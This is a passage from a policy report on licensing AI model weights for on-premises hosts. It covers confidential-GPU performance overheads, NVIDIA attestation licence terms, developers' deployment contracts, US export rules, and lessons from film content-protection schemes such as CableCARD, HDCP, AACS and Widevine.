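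Measurements by others vary much more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers the B200, also a Blackwell GPU. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but probably have a stake in the results. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym rented a single H100 in Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz also tested the H100, at ETH Zurich, for *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

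| Measured by | GPUs | Load and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | 397-billion-parameter model, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200 | 229-billion-parameter model, patched software, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200 | Same model, software and answer length | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200 | Same model and software, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
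| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8-billion-parameter model, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, fixed request rate | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Less loss with larger batches and inputs | 4–8% |

In protected mode, the arithmetic inside the GPU runs at nearly full speed. Asad and Grunseid found that the slowdown comes from communication. Encrypting each command the processor sends to the GPU adds about 12 microseconds. One such delay is negligible, but their test program sent about 181 commands for every step of text generation and took 2.4 times as long in protected mode. When they bundled each step's commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%.

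The loss of 34–39% has a related cause. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the server is still copying the last one back. In protected mode, the unpatched software waited for each copy to finish. A patch moved the copying to a separate worker, and the loss on a single GPU fell below 1% in a test with another model. A bank that sees a 35% slowdown should therefore check its software before concluding that the hardware is the cause.

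Encrypting the traffic between GPUs takes about 10–18% of the bandwidth of their connections, and software can't remove this overhead. The traffic is heaviest while the model processes the prompt, so longer answers spread the overhead over more tokens. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a similar pattern on the H200, with high overhead for small batches and short inputs.

Wang and colleagues report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower, protected throughput. Measured against normal mode, the losses are the 15.0% and 17.5% in the table. The reported percentages are still useful for budgeting because they give the extra hardware the bank would need to handle the same load. By the same calculation, a 39% loss means about 64% more GPUs.

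Users also notice the wait before an answer starts, which rose by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one in Wang and colleagues' test. The larger model also reached its limit at a lower load, 0.84 requests a second against 1.01 in normal mode. The researchers suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar machines and then testing with the real workload.

Loading the model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds from the processor to a protected GPU of between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second in different tests, compared with about 52 normally. At those speeds, a 90-gigabyte model would take 9 to 26 seconds to copy to the GPU instead of about 2. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the protected virtual machine takes.

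Protected mode may even affect the model's answers. It disables the precise timers that some serving software uses to choose the fastest kernel, and it blocks one method of combining results from several GPUs, so the software may use different kernels. Since kernels round differently, the developer should run its output tests in protected mode too. Faults will also be harder to trace in this mode, because it switches off the GPU's profiling tools to prevent leaks.

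These figures don't establish the loss for the example host, because NVIDIA, Asad and Grunseid, and Wang and colleagues all used Intel's TEE, whereas the bank's server has AMD processors and a different type of GPU. With one GPU per virtual machine, the server avoids the slowdown from encrypted traffic between GPUs, so its loss could be anywhere from under 1% to more than a third, depending largely on the software. The bank should measure the loss with prompts and answers of realistic length, and restart the machine before each run. Asad and Grunseid once recorded a 16% loss on a workload that actually lost 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state.

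## Setting the licence terms

Once the bank's server has passed its checks and received the model key, the bank can still do things that attestation won't reveal, such as selling access to a company the developer refuses to serve, training a cheaper model on the model's answers, or keeping quiet about an intruder in the machine room. A contract can forbid resale and training on the answers, and require the bank to report break-ins.

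The contract also settles who pays if the weights leak, whether the developer may inspect the site, and what the bank must do with its copies when the licence ends. But the developer can enforce the contract only after discovering a breach, and must then prove that the breach occurred. Damages may be an adequate remedy for the mid-value commercial model described earlier, because the loss is mainly financial and a bank can usually pay. They would not undo an attack carried out using the model with dangerous cyber capability. If a state runs the data centre, the developer may also have little chance of winning in that state's courts.

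A developer therefore needs the contract as well as the technical check, as film studios did with the makers of televisions and players. The developer's licence to the bank also depends on other parties. NVIDIA sets its own licence terms for the software that checks its GPUs, and a government may have to approve the site before anyone can ship the chips there.

### NVIDIA's licence for its attestation software

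NVIDIA's terms for confidential computing, last modified on 4 September 2026, cover its attestation software and the online services behind it. These services publish reference values for NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, report whether a certificate is still valid, and return a signed pass or fail result on a GPU's evidence.

Anyone may use these free of charge to develop a product. Commercial use needs a paid licence, which a company has to buy before it offers or distributes the product. Under the full terms, a bank that processes loan applications with the model needs a licence even if only its own staff use it, because free use is limited to development and the bank has finished developing. NVIDIA's *End-user License Agreement* describes the use that needs a licence as a "paid commercial service", which might suggest otherwise if read alone. Paying customers also get a service-level agreement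 for the online services, which is useful because a key broker that can't reach those services may have to refuse the key.

Fortanix supplies the verifier on the example host, so it is probably NVIDIA's customer, with the bank and the model developer as end users of its product. NVIDIA makes its customer responsible for that product and any liability connected with it. In the general software agreement that these terms belong to, NVIDIA also requires customers to bind their end users to terms at least as protective as its own. If the verifier wrongly accepted a GPU, the developer would probably have to complain to Fortanix.

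The terms give the developer one useful right, to use NVIDIA's services directly, because NVIDIA's customers are not allowed to block their end users from doing so. The developer can therefore have NVIDIA check a GPU's evidence and compare the result with Fortanix's.

Through the online services, NVIDIA collects attestation data and telemetry from its software, and may collect the IP address and the certificates that identify each GPU. It could probably work out from this which GPUs a bank uses and how often the bank restarts a model. A bank may not mind, but the operator of a state data centre could well object. NVIDIA promises to delete the data once it no longer needs them to provide the service, maintain security or fix faults.

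The list of data includes the GPU's "device unique identity key pair". Read literally, this covers the private key the GPU uses to sign its evidence, and anyone with that key could impersonate the GPU. The wording is probably careless drafting, since the key is supposed to stay inside the chip, but a developer with a dangerous model should ask NVIDIA to confirm this.

Customers must keep records of their commercial use during the subscription and for at least three years afterwards. NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect these records, at most once a year unless an earlier audit found a violation. A customer that has underpaid owes the difference with interest, and pays for the audit if the shortfall exceeds 5%. These rules mainly protect NVIDIA's income. A separate clause requires customers to give NVIDIA the information it needs to ensure appropriate security measures, but doesn't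 give the model developer a right to see it.

NVIDIA accepts very little liability if its technology fails. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a year for the licence, and a fault in the attestation service lets a thief take a model that cost $50 million to train. Under the general agreement, NVIDIA's total liability is normally capped at what it received for the product in the previous 12 months, here $100,000, and excludes lost profits. For free software the cap is $100. The caps don't apply to fraud, breaches of confidentiality or violations of the other party's intellectual property, but a fault that an outsider exploits doesn't clearly fall under any of these exceptions.

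NVIDIA's software licence warrants only that the software will substantially match its documentation for 30 days after delivery. NVIDIA also states that it has not tested or certified the software for critical applications. Customers need NVIDIA's written permission to claim that it endorses their products, so a cloud company can't present its licence as a certificate.

NVIDIA may also terminate the licence if the customer fails to fix a material breach within 30 days, or within five days if the breach is an unpaid bill. It may do the same if it reasonably judges that the law requires termination. The customer then has to stop using the software and destroy its copies. If that customer runs the developer's verifier, the developer may be unable to check the bank's GPUs the next time the model starts. The developer should therefore find out who holds the NVIDIA licence and when it expires.

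### The end of the 24-hour rule

A company can use software called Trust Outpost to keep local copies of NVIDIA's reference values and certificate information. It can then check GPUs when the connection to NVIDIA fails, but the copies may be out of date.

NVIDIA's November 2025 terms required customers who stored its results to refresh them at least every 24 hours or warn their users that the results were stale. The current terms have no such limit, but customers must publish how often they store new results and state that NVIDIA may update its own more frequently. Both versions require customers to tell their users promptly when NVIDIA revokes a result and to explain how to fix any resulting security problem.

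Suppose someone extracts the signing key from a GPU, and NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate on Monday at noon. A verification company last refreshed its copy on Sunday at midnight. Under the 2025 terms, it had to refresh the copy by midnight on Monday or mark it as stale. Under the current terms, it can choose to refresh only on Sundays, as long as it says so publicly. It still has to pass on the revocation "promptly", but NVIDIA doesn't define the word, and the company may not learn of the revocation until its next refresh. In the meantime, a broker relying on the stored copy could release the model key to the compromised GPU.

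NVIDIA gives no reason for the change. It may have wanted to accommodate sites without an outside connection, which would struggle to refresh anything daily.

A developer can restore the limit in its own contract with the verification company. The developer can also enforce the limit technically, because certificate-status responses normally carry a signed date and the broker can reject any that are more than 24 hours old. But a day-long loss of connection to NVIDIA would then stop the bank from restarting the model.

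### What Google, Mistral and Cohere ask of their customers

Some developers publish terms for running their models on customers' premises. A large bank would probably negotiate changes, so these show where talks begin.

Google has a set of terms for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, the version of its on-premises package designed to run without an outside connection. The French developer Mistral has additional terms for customers who use its models on their own infrastructure (Mistral AI, 2026, March version). Its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) apply to purchases through cloud providers and resellers. Cohere's *Client License Agreement*, updated in July 2026, also covers purchases through partners.

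| Subject | Google | Mistral AI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Google approves the customer's systems in writing; Gemini runs only where Google operates the system | Mistral recommends a configuration, and the customer is responsible for it | Customer provides the environment; Cohere specifies the GPUs |
| Protecting the weights | Access for necessary staff only, secured rooms, surveillance, access logs | At least as much care as the customer takes with its own similar secrets | Customer is solely responsible for the security of its environment |
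| Fine-tuning | Customer has sole use of the result; Google owns the rights in it | Customer owns its own additions, where the terms allow them | No modification unless the contract permits it |
| Inspection | Under the main agreement | Once a year, with access to premises and computers | On ten days' notice |
| End of the licence | Delete the models from all systems | Destroy all copies and certify this within seven days | Delete within five days, and certify this if Cohere asks |

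Google has the strictest rules on hardware. Its general-purpose software may run on any customer Systems that Google has approved in writing, but the foundation models in its Gemini platform are available only on systems Google operates. The customer receives no licence to the models and may not download any part of them. A bank that orders Gemini on these terms is therefore much like an API customer, except that the server answering its requests is in its own building.

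Google still expects the customer to guard that building by securing rooms, setting rules for escorting visitors, restricting external storage devices and recording who has had custody of the hardware. These resemble the measures RAND lists for AI companies at SL3, though Google requires only "reasonable" ones. If the bank breaks these terms, Google may immediately suspend or end the bank's use of the models.

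Mistral's standard for protecting the weights depends on how carefully the customer protects its own systems. A bank that guards its payment systems closely has to treat the weights with similar care, while a careless company could comply with much weaker protection. Mistral also watermarks each copy it supplies with accessible weights, so that it can trace a leaked model to a customer. The watermark could give a developer the proof it would need in court if the mark survives attempts to remove it, but Mistral's terms don't explain how the watermark works.

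According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, each customer receives a licence key to fetch the model containers. The key only determines who can obtain them, so it is a much weaker control than the attested key release described earlier. After the download, Cohere may be unable to see the host at all, since its *Private Deployment Overview* says customers can isolate the model completely from the network.

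### Location, fine-tuning and filters

Cohere forbids anyone to use its products from Belarus, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Syria, and can add other places. The rule covers users as well as servers, so a bank with a host in Istanbul would break it if staff at a Hong Kong branch sent prompts to the model.

A developer that relies on physical security should name the building as well as the country in the licence, because guards and cameras in one data centre don't protect a server in another. The order form for Google Distributed Cloud Edge, another of Google's on-premises products, identifies where the customer will host Google's equipment, and the customer is liable if the equipment is lost or damaged there.

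Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but the clauses on it mostly deal with ownership. Cohere's documentation mentions fine-tuning as a benefit of private deployment, yet its licence forbids customers to modify the products unless the contract expressly allows it. A bank that buys through a partner should therefore get permission in writing. Google promises not to use a model that a customer has fine-tuned, even after the contract ends, but the bank must delete the model then. Mistral's customers must also destroy customised versions. A bank could lose months of work, so it should keep its training data separately.

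A developer worried about misuse would need a different clause, one that requires the bank to submit every fine-tuned version for testing.

The published terms are also weak on safety filters. When a Google service lets customers turn off or change the filters, they become solely responsible for the output. Mistral's partner terms have a similar rule for its output filters, although they also prohibit bypassing moderation. Making customers responsible gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't keep the filters on. For the model with dangerous cyber capability, the developer should forbid any change to the filters and enforce the ban through the measured image.

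### Inspections and reports of break-ins

Mistral may audit direct customers once a year on 10 business days' notice. Customers who use its models on their own infrastructure through a reseller get 30 business days' notice and an outside auditor with no competing interests. Mistral can demand access to premises and computers in both cases, and its audit rights last for a year after the contract ends.

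Thirty business days' notice is about six weeks, which is plenty of time to remove an unauthorised copy. Even a surprise visit couldn't prove that no copy exists, because a model fits on a few storage drives that could be kept elsewhere. An audit is better at finding servers that are missing or have been opened. The inspector can compare the processors in the room with the chip identifiers in the developer's attestation records, then look for broken seals and unfamiliar devices. The developer should reserve the right to a prompt inspection after a suspicious event, as well as the yearly one.

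The bank will want limits too, because an inspector with access to its computers might see customers' data. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality is a sensible compromise. Security testing can also cause a conflict, since banks often have to test the systems they depend on, but Mistral's partner terms prohibit vulnerability and penetration tests of its products. The contract should specify who may test the host, when, and who receives the results. It should also cover performance data, because NVIDIA's general agreement restricts customers from disclosing benchmark results for its software to third parties, and the model developer may count as one.

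The wording of the duty to report a break-in affects how quickly the developer can react. Mistral's direct customers must immediately report any "suspected or actual" access to the weights. The clause on weights in its partner terms covers unauthorised access but doesn't mention suspicion, so a reseller's customer might wait until it was sure a breach had occurred. Google asks for prompt notice once the customer becomes aware of a breach. A developer should require customers to report suspected breaches too, so that it can withhold the next key while the bank investigates. Some reports will be false alarms, but these do far less harm than a week's delay after a real theft.

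### Liability and the return of the weights

Mistral and Cohere cap their own liability at what the customer paid for the product in the previous 12 months. Their published terms contain no matching cap for the customer. Mistral's partner terms expressly leave liability unlimited for breaches of the licence, its restrictions or confidentiality. A bank that leaked the weights could in principle owe the whole loss, and its lawyers would probably ask for a cap.

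Unlimited liability protects the developer less than it seems to. The developer has to show that the leak came from this bank, estimate the model's value, and collect the money. It may also have to sue abroad. Cohere's agreement requires lawsuits to be filed in Toronto, although Cohere may seek an injunction elsewhere to protect its intellectual property. Mistral's partner terms require them to be filed in Paris, or in California for US customers. A judgment from any of these courts helps only if the bank has assets in that court's jurisdiction or courts in the bank's home country will enforce it.

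Customers have less protection when they use a preview release. Under Google's air-gapped terms, the company's liability for a preview is normally capped at $25,000, and customers should not use previews for personal or regulated data unless Google says otherwise. Gemini on Dell servers began as a preview, so a bank should check which terms apply before giving the model real customer records.

When the licence ends, the customer's statement that it has deleted the weights is only a signed promise. If the weights are encrypted, the developer can also stop releasing the key.

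Without a technical means of enforcing it, suspension can depend on the customer's cooperation. In its partner terms, Mistral reserves the right to suspend access but also states that it has no access to the infrastructure. Cohere reserves the right to build in measures that verify or prevent unauthorised use. A bank should find out what such measures can do, since a faulty one might shut down a model the bank is using lawfully.

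The bank may also lose its licence through no fault of its own. Mistral's partner terms end automatically if Mistral's agreement with the cloud provider or reseller ends. A bank that depends on the model should ask for a transition period, which a developer can usually grant safely if the host keeps passing its checks.

### A licence tied to one class of GPU

A licence may tie the model to one class of GPU. NVIDIA also warns that a licence for one validated profile might not cover another. Suppose the bank's licence covers only the profile with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and the bank keeps a backup server with B200 GPUs in a second data centre. If the first server fails, the bank has no right to run the model on the backup, even if the backup is secure and fast enough.

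The developer may have good reasons for the restriction. It may have tested the model's answers on only one type of GPU, or found that the memory connections on another are too easy to reach. It may also want to charge more for a faster chip that can serve more users. The bank should ask which reason applies, because more testing can remove a security objection, but the two sides would have to settle a commercial one by agreeing on a price.

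This restriction is unusually easy to enforce because the broker can refuse the key to any other type of GPU. The contract has to be equally exact. A licence for "Blackwell GPUs" would cover both of the bank's servers, even though their memory and connections differ. The parties can avoid this by citing a numbered version of the validated profile.

They also need a procedure for changing the profile. If a card fails and the manufacturer no longer sells it, the bank can't wait months for the developer to consider a replacement. The contract could give the developer ten working days to test a substitute. Meanwhile, the bank could keep running the server on the remaining seven GPUs, if the profile allows it.

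### Government approval of the receiving data centre

A developer and a bank that agree on every term may still need a government's permission. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and sellers need an export licence for many destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, has long had a validated end-user programme that lets approved foreign companies receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024 (BIS, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

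During the review, applicants may have to give details of their customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country's government also has to assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway to Export Advanced* (2024) adds that the review covers physical security and cybersecurity.

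Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) explains that a shipment has to match the items, name and address in the approved entry. If an operator moved approved servers to a new building across town, the approval for the old address wouldn't automatically cover the new one. Data centres in China and other arms-embargoed countries (the US government's Country Group D:5) can't apply.

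For a model developer, this approval has an advantage over most of the certificates discussed earlier, because the reviewer is a government with no stake in selling the server and it examines the site as well as the product. But BIS is mainly concerned with where American chips go and who uses them, so its approval doesn't show that the TEE resists attacks by the building's owner or that the host is running the right software. The developer may not see the evidence behind the approval either. It can reasonably count the approval as one check on the site, then do its own checks on the machine.

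The programme is probably a better fit for cloud companies that buy many chips than for a bank that buys one server. The bank's supplier may find it easier to apply for an ordinary export licence, if it needs one at all.

### The AI diffusion rule and the position at the end of 2026

In January 2025 BIS issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which created two kinds of validated end user, universal and national. A notice to exporters, *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), describes universal status as a single authorisation for data centres that own their computing capacity. The rule took effect on 13 January, and most of its requirements were due to apply from mid-May.

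The rule also introduced the first US export control specifically on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except open-weight models. Exporting covered weights would have required a licence for most destinations, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. A developer that wanted to put such a model on a foreign bank's server might therefore have needed a licence for the weights as well as the chips.

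On 13 May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and promised a replacement. It told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The announcement did not remove the rule's text from the regulations, because that requires a formal notice. That text included changes to parts of the 2024 data-centre programme.

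The position at the end of 2026 is therefore uncertain. If the policy announced in May 2025 still applies and no replacement has taken effect, a developer does not need a US export licence for closed weights solely because of the computing power used to train them. Chip controls, sanctions, and restrictions on military and other prohibited users can still block a delivery. Before signing, the developer should check the current regulations for any control on weights and for the form of site approval available.

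To allow for changes in the law, the contract can make any required approval a condition of the first key release and oblige the bank to report at once if it loses that approval. The developer also needs the right to stop releasing keys immediately if continuing would be illegal, without waiting through the 30 days that a bank might get to fix an ordinary breach. The bank's own government may make conflicting demands, such as ordering the bank to give officials access to the server. The contract can't override such an order, but it can require the bank to warn the developer where the law allows.

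### Terms for the developer's contract

The broker also gives the developer some power to enforce duties that attestation can't check. If the bank refuses an inspection or fails to report a break-in, the developer can withhold the next key instead of suing. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because there is no key to withhold.

The bank needs protection against misuse of the developer's power to stop the model, particularly if the bank's customers depend on it. The contract could let the developer stop the model immediately only for a suspected theft, a serious security flaw or a legal prohibition, and require notice for any other reason. The developer then couldn't shut down the bank's customer service overnight over an unpaid invoice.

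In the table, "technically" means that the hardware, the guest or the broker can enforce the term without the bank's cooperation, within the limits of the hardware's protection. "Partly" means that a technical control helps but leaves some enforcement to inspectors or a court. "Only in court" means that enforcement depends on the contract, though the developer may also be able to withhold the next key.

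| Term | Enforceable | How, and what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model only on the approved GPU class and firmware | Technically | Broker refuses a key to other hardware |
| Keep the approved software and misuse filters | Technically | Measured image includes the filters and their settings |
| Check certificates against information no more than 24 hours old | Technically | Broker rejects older responses |
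| Fine-tune only with permission | Technically | Guest refuses additional weights, and broker refuses unapproved images |
| Stop using the model when the licence ends | Technically, if the host must regularly renew its authorisation | Without renewal, a running copy may continue until it restarts |
| Keep the server at the named address | Partly | Chip identifiers show which machine it is; an inspector has to confirm where it is |
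| Maintain any required government approval | Partly | Developer withholds the key once it learns that the approval has ended |
| Do not train a competing model on the answers | Partly | Query limits slow the copying; a court has to deal with the rest |
| Destroy all copies at the end | Partly | Withholding the key makes encrypted copies useless; a readable copy remains usable |
| Do not sell access to others | Only in court | Attestation doesn't show who is sending the prompts |
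| Report suspected break-ins immediately | Only in court | Developer may never learn of an incident that the bank hides |
| Admit inspectors and keep records | Only in court | Bank controls the building and its own files |
| Pay for losses if the weights leak | Only in court | Developer has to prove the source of the leak and the amount of the loss |

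## How certification worked for television and film devices

Long before AI developers, film studios faced the problem of protecting films sold to people who own the player, which has to decrypt a film to show it. The studios responded by licensing the decryption keys. A manufacturer that wants keys for its players signs a contract with the organisation that issues them, and the contract contains two sets of rules for the product. Microsoft's *Compliance & Robustness Rules*, written for its PlayReady system, defines both. Compliance rules specify how the product must behave, including how it may access a film and pass it on, and robustness rules specify how well it must protect each secret.

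An inference host could have the same two kinds of rule. A compliance rule could forbid the host from writing readable weights to disk, and a robustness rule could require it to prevent an administrator with a debugger from reading them.

### CableCARD

American cable companies scramble their channels, and most of their customers rented a set-top box to watch them. A section of US communications law was supposed to let people buy a device in a shop instead. The CableCARD made this possible by putting the cable company's security on a removable card, which the company supplied and the customer put into a television or recorder from another manufacturer (the "host device"). The card unscrambled a channel and scrambled it again before passing it to the host, so that nobody could copy the signal in between. The second scrambling used a patented technology called DFAST, so the host's manufacturer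 needed a licence for it.

The cable and electronics industries negotiated the arrangement and filed it with the US communications regulator, the FCC, on 19 December 2002. The FCC adopted rules based on it in September 2003, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts "Plug and Play" Rules for Digital Cable Systems* (2003). In its notice, the FCC (2003) set criteria that a product had to meet before its maker could call it "digital cable ready". Makers also couldn't describe a television as "cable compatible" unless it had the listed features. The rules required cable companies to support digital cable ready products and limited the copying restrictions they could impose.

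CableLabs, the cable companies' research organisation, ran the tests and licensed DFAST. A manufacturer had to send its first model to CableLabs or another qualified laboratory. Once that model had passed, the manufacturer could test later models itself. The DFAST licence had compliance rules, such as limits on where a host could send a protected programme, and robustness rules against tampering. If a manufacturer and CableLabs disagreed about these rules, either could petition the FCC. The cable companies controlled revocation, because a card and its host worked only with their authorisation.

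The cable companies behind CableLabs rented out boxes that competed with the devices it tested. They also had little reason to make CableCARDs work well, since their own boxes had the security built in. The FCC tried to change this with the "integration ban", which required cable companies to use CableCARDs in their own boxes from 1 July 2007.

The cable industry's trade association reported the results to the FCC. The first row below comes from Digital TV News' *CableCARD Deployment and Support*. The others come from three Next TV articles: *CableCard Deployments Eclipse 40 Million Mark* (2013), *CableCARD Deployments Top 50 Million* and *CableCARDs in MSO-Supplied Boxes Hold Steady at 55M* (2016).

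| Report | Companies counted | Cards in retail devices | Cards in companies' own boxes | Own boxes per retail device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the ban began | 10 | 372,000 | 6.2 million | 17 |
| Early 2013 | 9 | 604,000 | 40 million | 66 |
| When own boxes passed 50 million | 9 | 623,000 | 50 million | 80 |
| April 2016 | 9 | 621,400 | 55 million | 89 |

Retail CableCARD use barely changed between the end of 2012 and 2016. Next TV reported the 2016 figure as a rise from 589,000 in February, but that seems to be a misreading. Cablefax's *CableCARD Deployments* shows that 589,000 was the count for the five largest companies and 621,000 was the count for all nine.

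The FCC had acknowledged well before then that the rule hadn't created a competitive retail market, according to Next TV's *MSOs Deployed Just 5,000 Standalone CableCards In Last Three Months*. In October 2010 it voted for changes that it said would "remedy shortcomings" (FCC, 2011). The new rules required cable companies to charge the same fee for a card in a retail device as for one in a leased box, and barred service fees that only owners of retail devices paid (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Adopts New CableCARD and Set-Top Box Rules*, 2010). The FCC also let customers install cards themselves and simplified testing and certification (Next TV, *Cable Operators Have Deployed 32M CableCard Set-Tops*).

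One of the changes shows how a certificate can go out of date while the product stays the same. The 2003 rules covered one-way devices, which receive channels but can't send anything back. Cable companies then adopted switched video, where the network sends some channels only when a viewer requests them. A one-way television still met its specification, but it couldn't make the request, so its owner lost those channels. The FCC had to add a rule giving retail devices access to them.

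In a law of 4 December 2014, Congress set the integration ban to lapse, as Next TV's *CableCARD Deployments Reach 54M* reports, and the ban expired a year later.

The 55 million cards in leased boxes show that the technology could work on a large scale, but the companies had no choice about using it. The low retail figure is a better guide to what customers wanted, though the counts don't establish why it was low. Renting may have been easier, and the missing channels can't have helped. The counts also aren't evidence about security, because they don't show whether anyone copied programmes from a certified device.

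### HDCP

HDCP protects a film on its way from a player to a television, usually over an HDMI cable. Intel developed it, and a separate company, Digital Content Protection, licenses it. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP Specification* (2023) has three parts: authentication of the receiving device, revocation, and encryption of the picture. The player checks the television's keys and confirms that they aren't on a list of revoked keys. Evain writes in *HDCP*, a review for the European Broadcasting Union, that the screen will probably stay black if the check fails.

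Under Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), a manufacturer pays $15,000 a year, plus $15,000 for each order of a million key sets, which works out to 1.5 cents per set. Under the compliance rules, a television may hold part of a film in memory for as long as it needs to display that part, but may not make a copy. A device that passes the picture on must encrypt it again.

The robustness rules forbid any switch, jumper or cuttable circuit trace that would turn the protection off. They also define the required strength by the attacker's tools. Nobody should be able to defeat the protection with a screwdriver, a soldering iron or an ordinary debugger, and an attacker with professional equipment, such as a logic analyser, should succeed "only with difficulty". This requirement is sensible because a test laboratory can try the listed tools. But a device can comply with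 the licence even if a skilled attacker with good equipment could break in, and a developer has reason to fear such an attack if the host's owner has a laboratory.

HDCP has no device certification. The licensor strongly recommends testing, and authorised centres offer it, but Digital Content Protection's *A Note about Licensing and Compliance* warns that a pass doesn't earn "any certification, endorsement or other statement of fitness". The manufacturer's own engineer fills in a robustness checklist of 19 questions. To answer one, the engineer changes a random byte of the program and checks whether it stops working. The system therefore relies on the manufacturer's own assessment, backed by penalties. A manufacturer that seriously breaches the compliance or robustness rules must pay its profits on the products concerned, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million. Studios can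 also ask a court to stop sales. They can request an inspection by an independent expert, but the manufacturer may refuse, and nobody may treat the refusal as evidence against it.

Digital Content Protection can revoke a key set if someone has copied it into a second device, if it has leaked or been stolen, or if a court or government agency requires it. It may not revoke keys merely because a product line is badly designed. The manufacturer normally gets 15 business days' notice and can take the dispute to arbitration, although a court can order a faster revocation in an emergency. If the arbitrator finds that the emergency revocation was wrong, Digital Content Protection can reverse it or pay up to $25 per device. Its total liability is limited to the annual fee, so a $15,000 fee would cover 600 televisions at $25 each.

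When new attack methods make an existing design too weak, the manufacturer has 18 months to stop selling it. Televisions already in people's homes are unaffected.

Researchers had demonstrated flaws in HDCP by 2001. In September 2010 somebody published its master key, which allows anyone to generate valid device keys, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. This made revocation useless for that version of HDCP, because an attacker could replace a blocked key with a new one. The damage was limited, since people who wanted to copy films were already attacking the discs directly. Legal action was still possible, and Intel threatened to sue anyone who made an unlicensed device. Digital Content Protection, the licensor, says it has had over 4,000 product listings removed from websites. Newer versions of HDCP use a different key system, in which the licensor signs a certificate for each receiving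 device.

### AACS

AACS encrypts high-definition films on disc, including Blu-ray. Its eight founders include two studios, Disney and Warner Bros., as well as makers of players and computers, such as Sony, Panasonic and Microsoft. Its licensing body, AACS LA, comes closer to certifying products than HDCP's licensing body does.

Under AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), an authorised certification entity tests a sample of the product. The tests must be objective and reproducible, with a pass or fail result, and the manufacturer also answers a yes-or-no questionnaire. A product that passes gets a limited safe harbour, which means nobody can claim damages or stop its sale over the aspects that the tests covered. This gives manufacturers a good reason to take the tests seriously, but studios lose these remedies even if a test misses a fault in something it was supposed to check.

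A manufacturer can certify its own player if AACS LA approves it as a certification entity and it submits the results. AACS LA can audit these certificates and withdraw its approval if it finds serious inaccuracies. A buyer would therefore have to ask whether an "AACS-certified" player was tested by an outside entity or by its manufacturer.

AACS LA has stronger powers to investigate than HDCP's licensor. If it or an eligible studio has good reason to suspect a breach, the manufacturer must give an independent expert the product, its design diagrams and its executable code, but not the source code. A breach that endangers the system's security costs the manufacturer $8 million. If the manufacturer has failed to fix such a breach in time, it can halve that sum by agreeing to have the affected keys cancelled instead of going to arbitration, so it has a reason not to delay.

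Revoking keys was also easier under AACS than it had been for DVDs. The DVD system gave every player of a given model the same keys, so revoking them would have disabled all those players. AACS gives each player its own keys, as the security firm ISE (2005) explains. New discs carry information that stops revoked players from playing them.

Attackers were decrypting high-definition discs by early 2007. Revoking a compromised player protected only discs made afterwards. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) models this as a game in which the attacker breaks into a new player every C days on average, at random times. Each compromised player can unlock any existing disc, but once the attacker uses it, the licensor can block it from unlocking future discs.

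Suppose the attacker always uses a new player immediately on every disc then on sale. A new disc is then safe until the next break-in, and the chance that it lasts t days is:

P = e^(−t/C)

If break-ins happen every 90 days on average, a disc has a 72% chance of staying secure for its first month and a less than 2% chance of staying secure for a year. A studio that earns much of its money soon after release might accept those odds.

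### Widevine's security levels

Google's Widevine protects streamed video on phones, televisions and web browsers. Google sorts devices into three levels. At L1, the device decrypts and processes the video inside a TEE. At L2, only the cryptography takes place there. L3 relies on software without a TEE.

The streaming service decides what devices at each level may receive. Many services send high definition only to L1 devices and a lower resolution to L3 devices. The service's licence for a video can also set compliance rules, such as how long the viewer may keep a downloaded copy. If a device's keys leak, Google can revoke its credentials, and a service can refuse the device or send it lower-quality video.

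In 2019 a researcher reported breaking L3. If a service sent L3 devices only low-resolution video, the break exposed only that less valuable copy. A model developer could similarly supply a small model to hosts with modest protection and keep its best model for hosts with stronger protection. This wouldn't work for the model with dangerous cyber capability unless the smaller version lacked that capability.

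### What a model developer can borrow

A studio can survive the loss of a film, because the film would have lost value with age anyway and the studio's other films are still protected. A single stolen copy of a model's weights gives the thief the whole asset. The developer of the mid-value commercial model described earlier wanted protection for 18 months. If we again make the crude assumption that attacks succeed at random and at a constant rate, a 99% chance of lasting that long would require an average of about 150 years between successful thefts across all the hosts that hold the weights. With ten equally secure hosts, each would have to average about 1,500 years between thefts. Security that is good enough for films could therefore be far too weak for weights.

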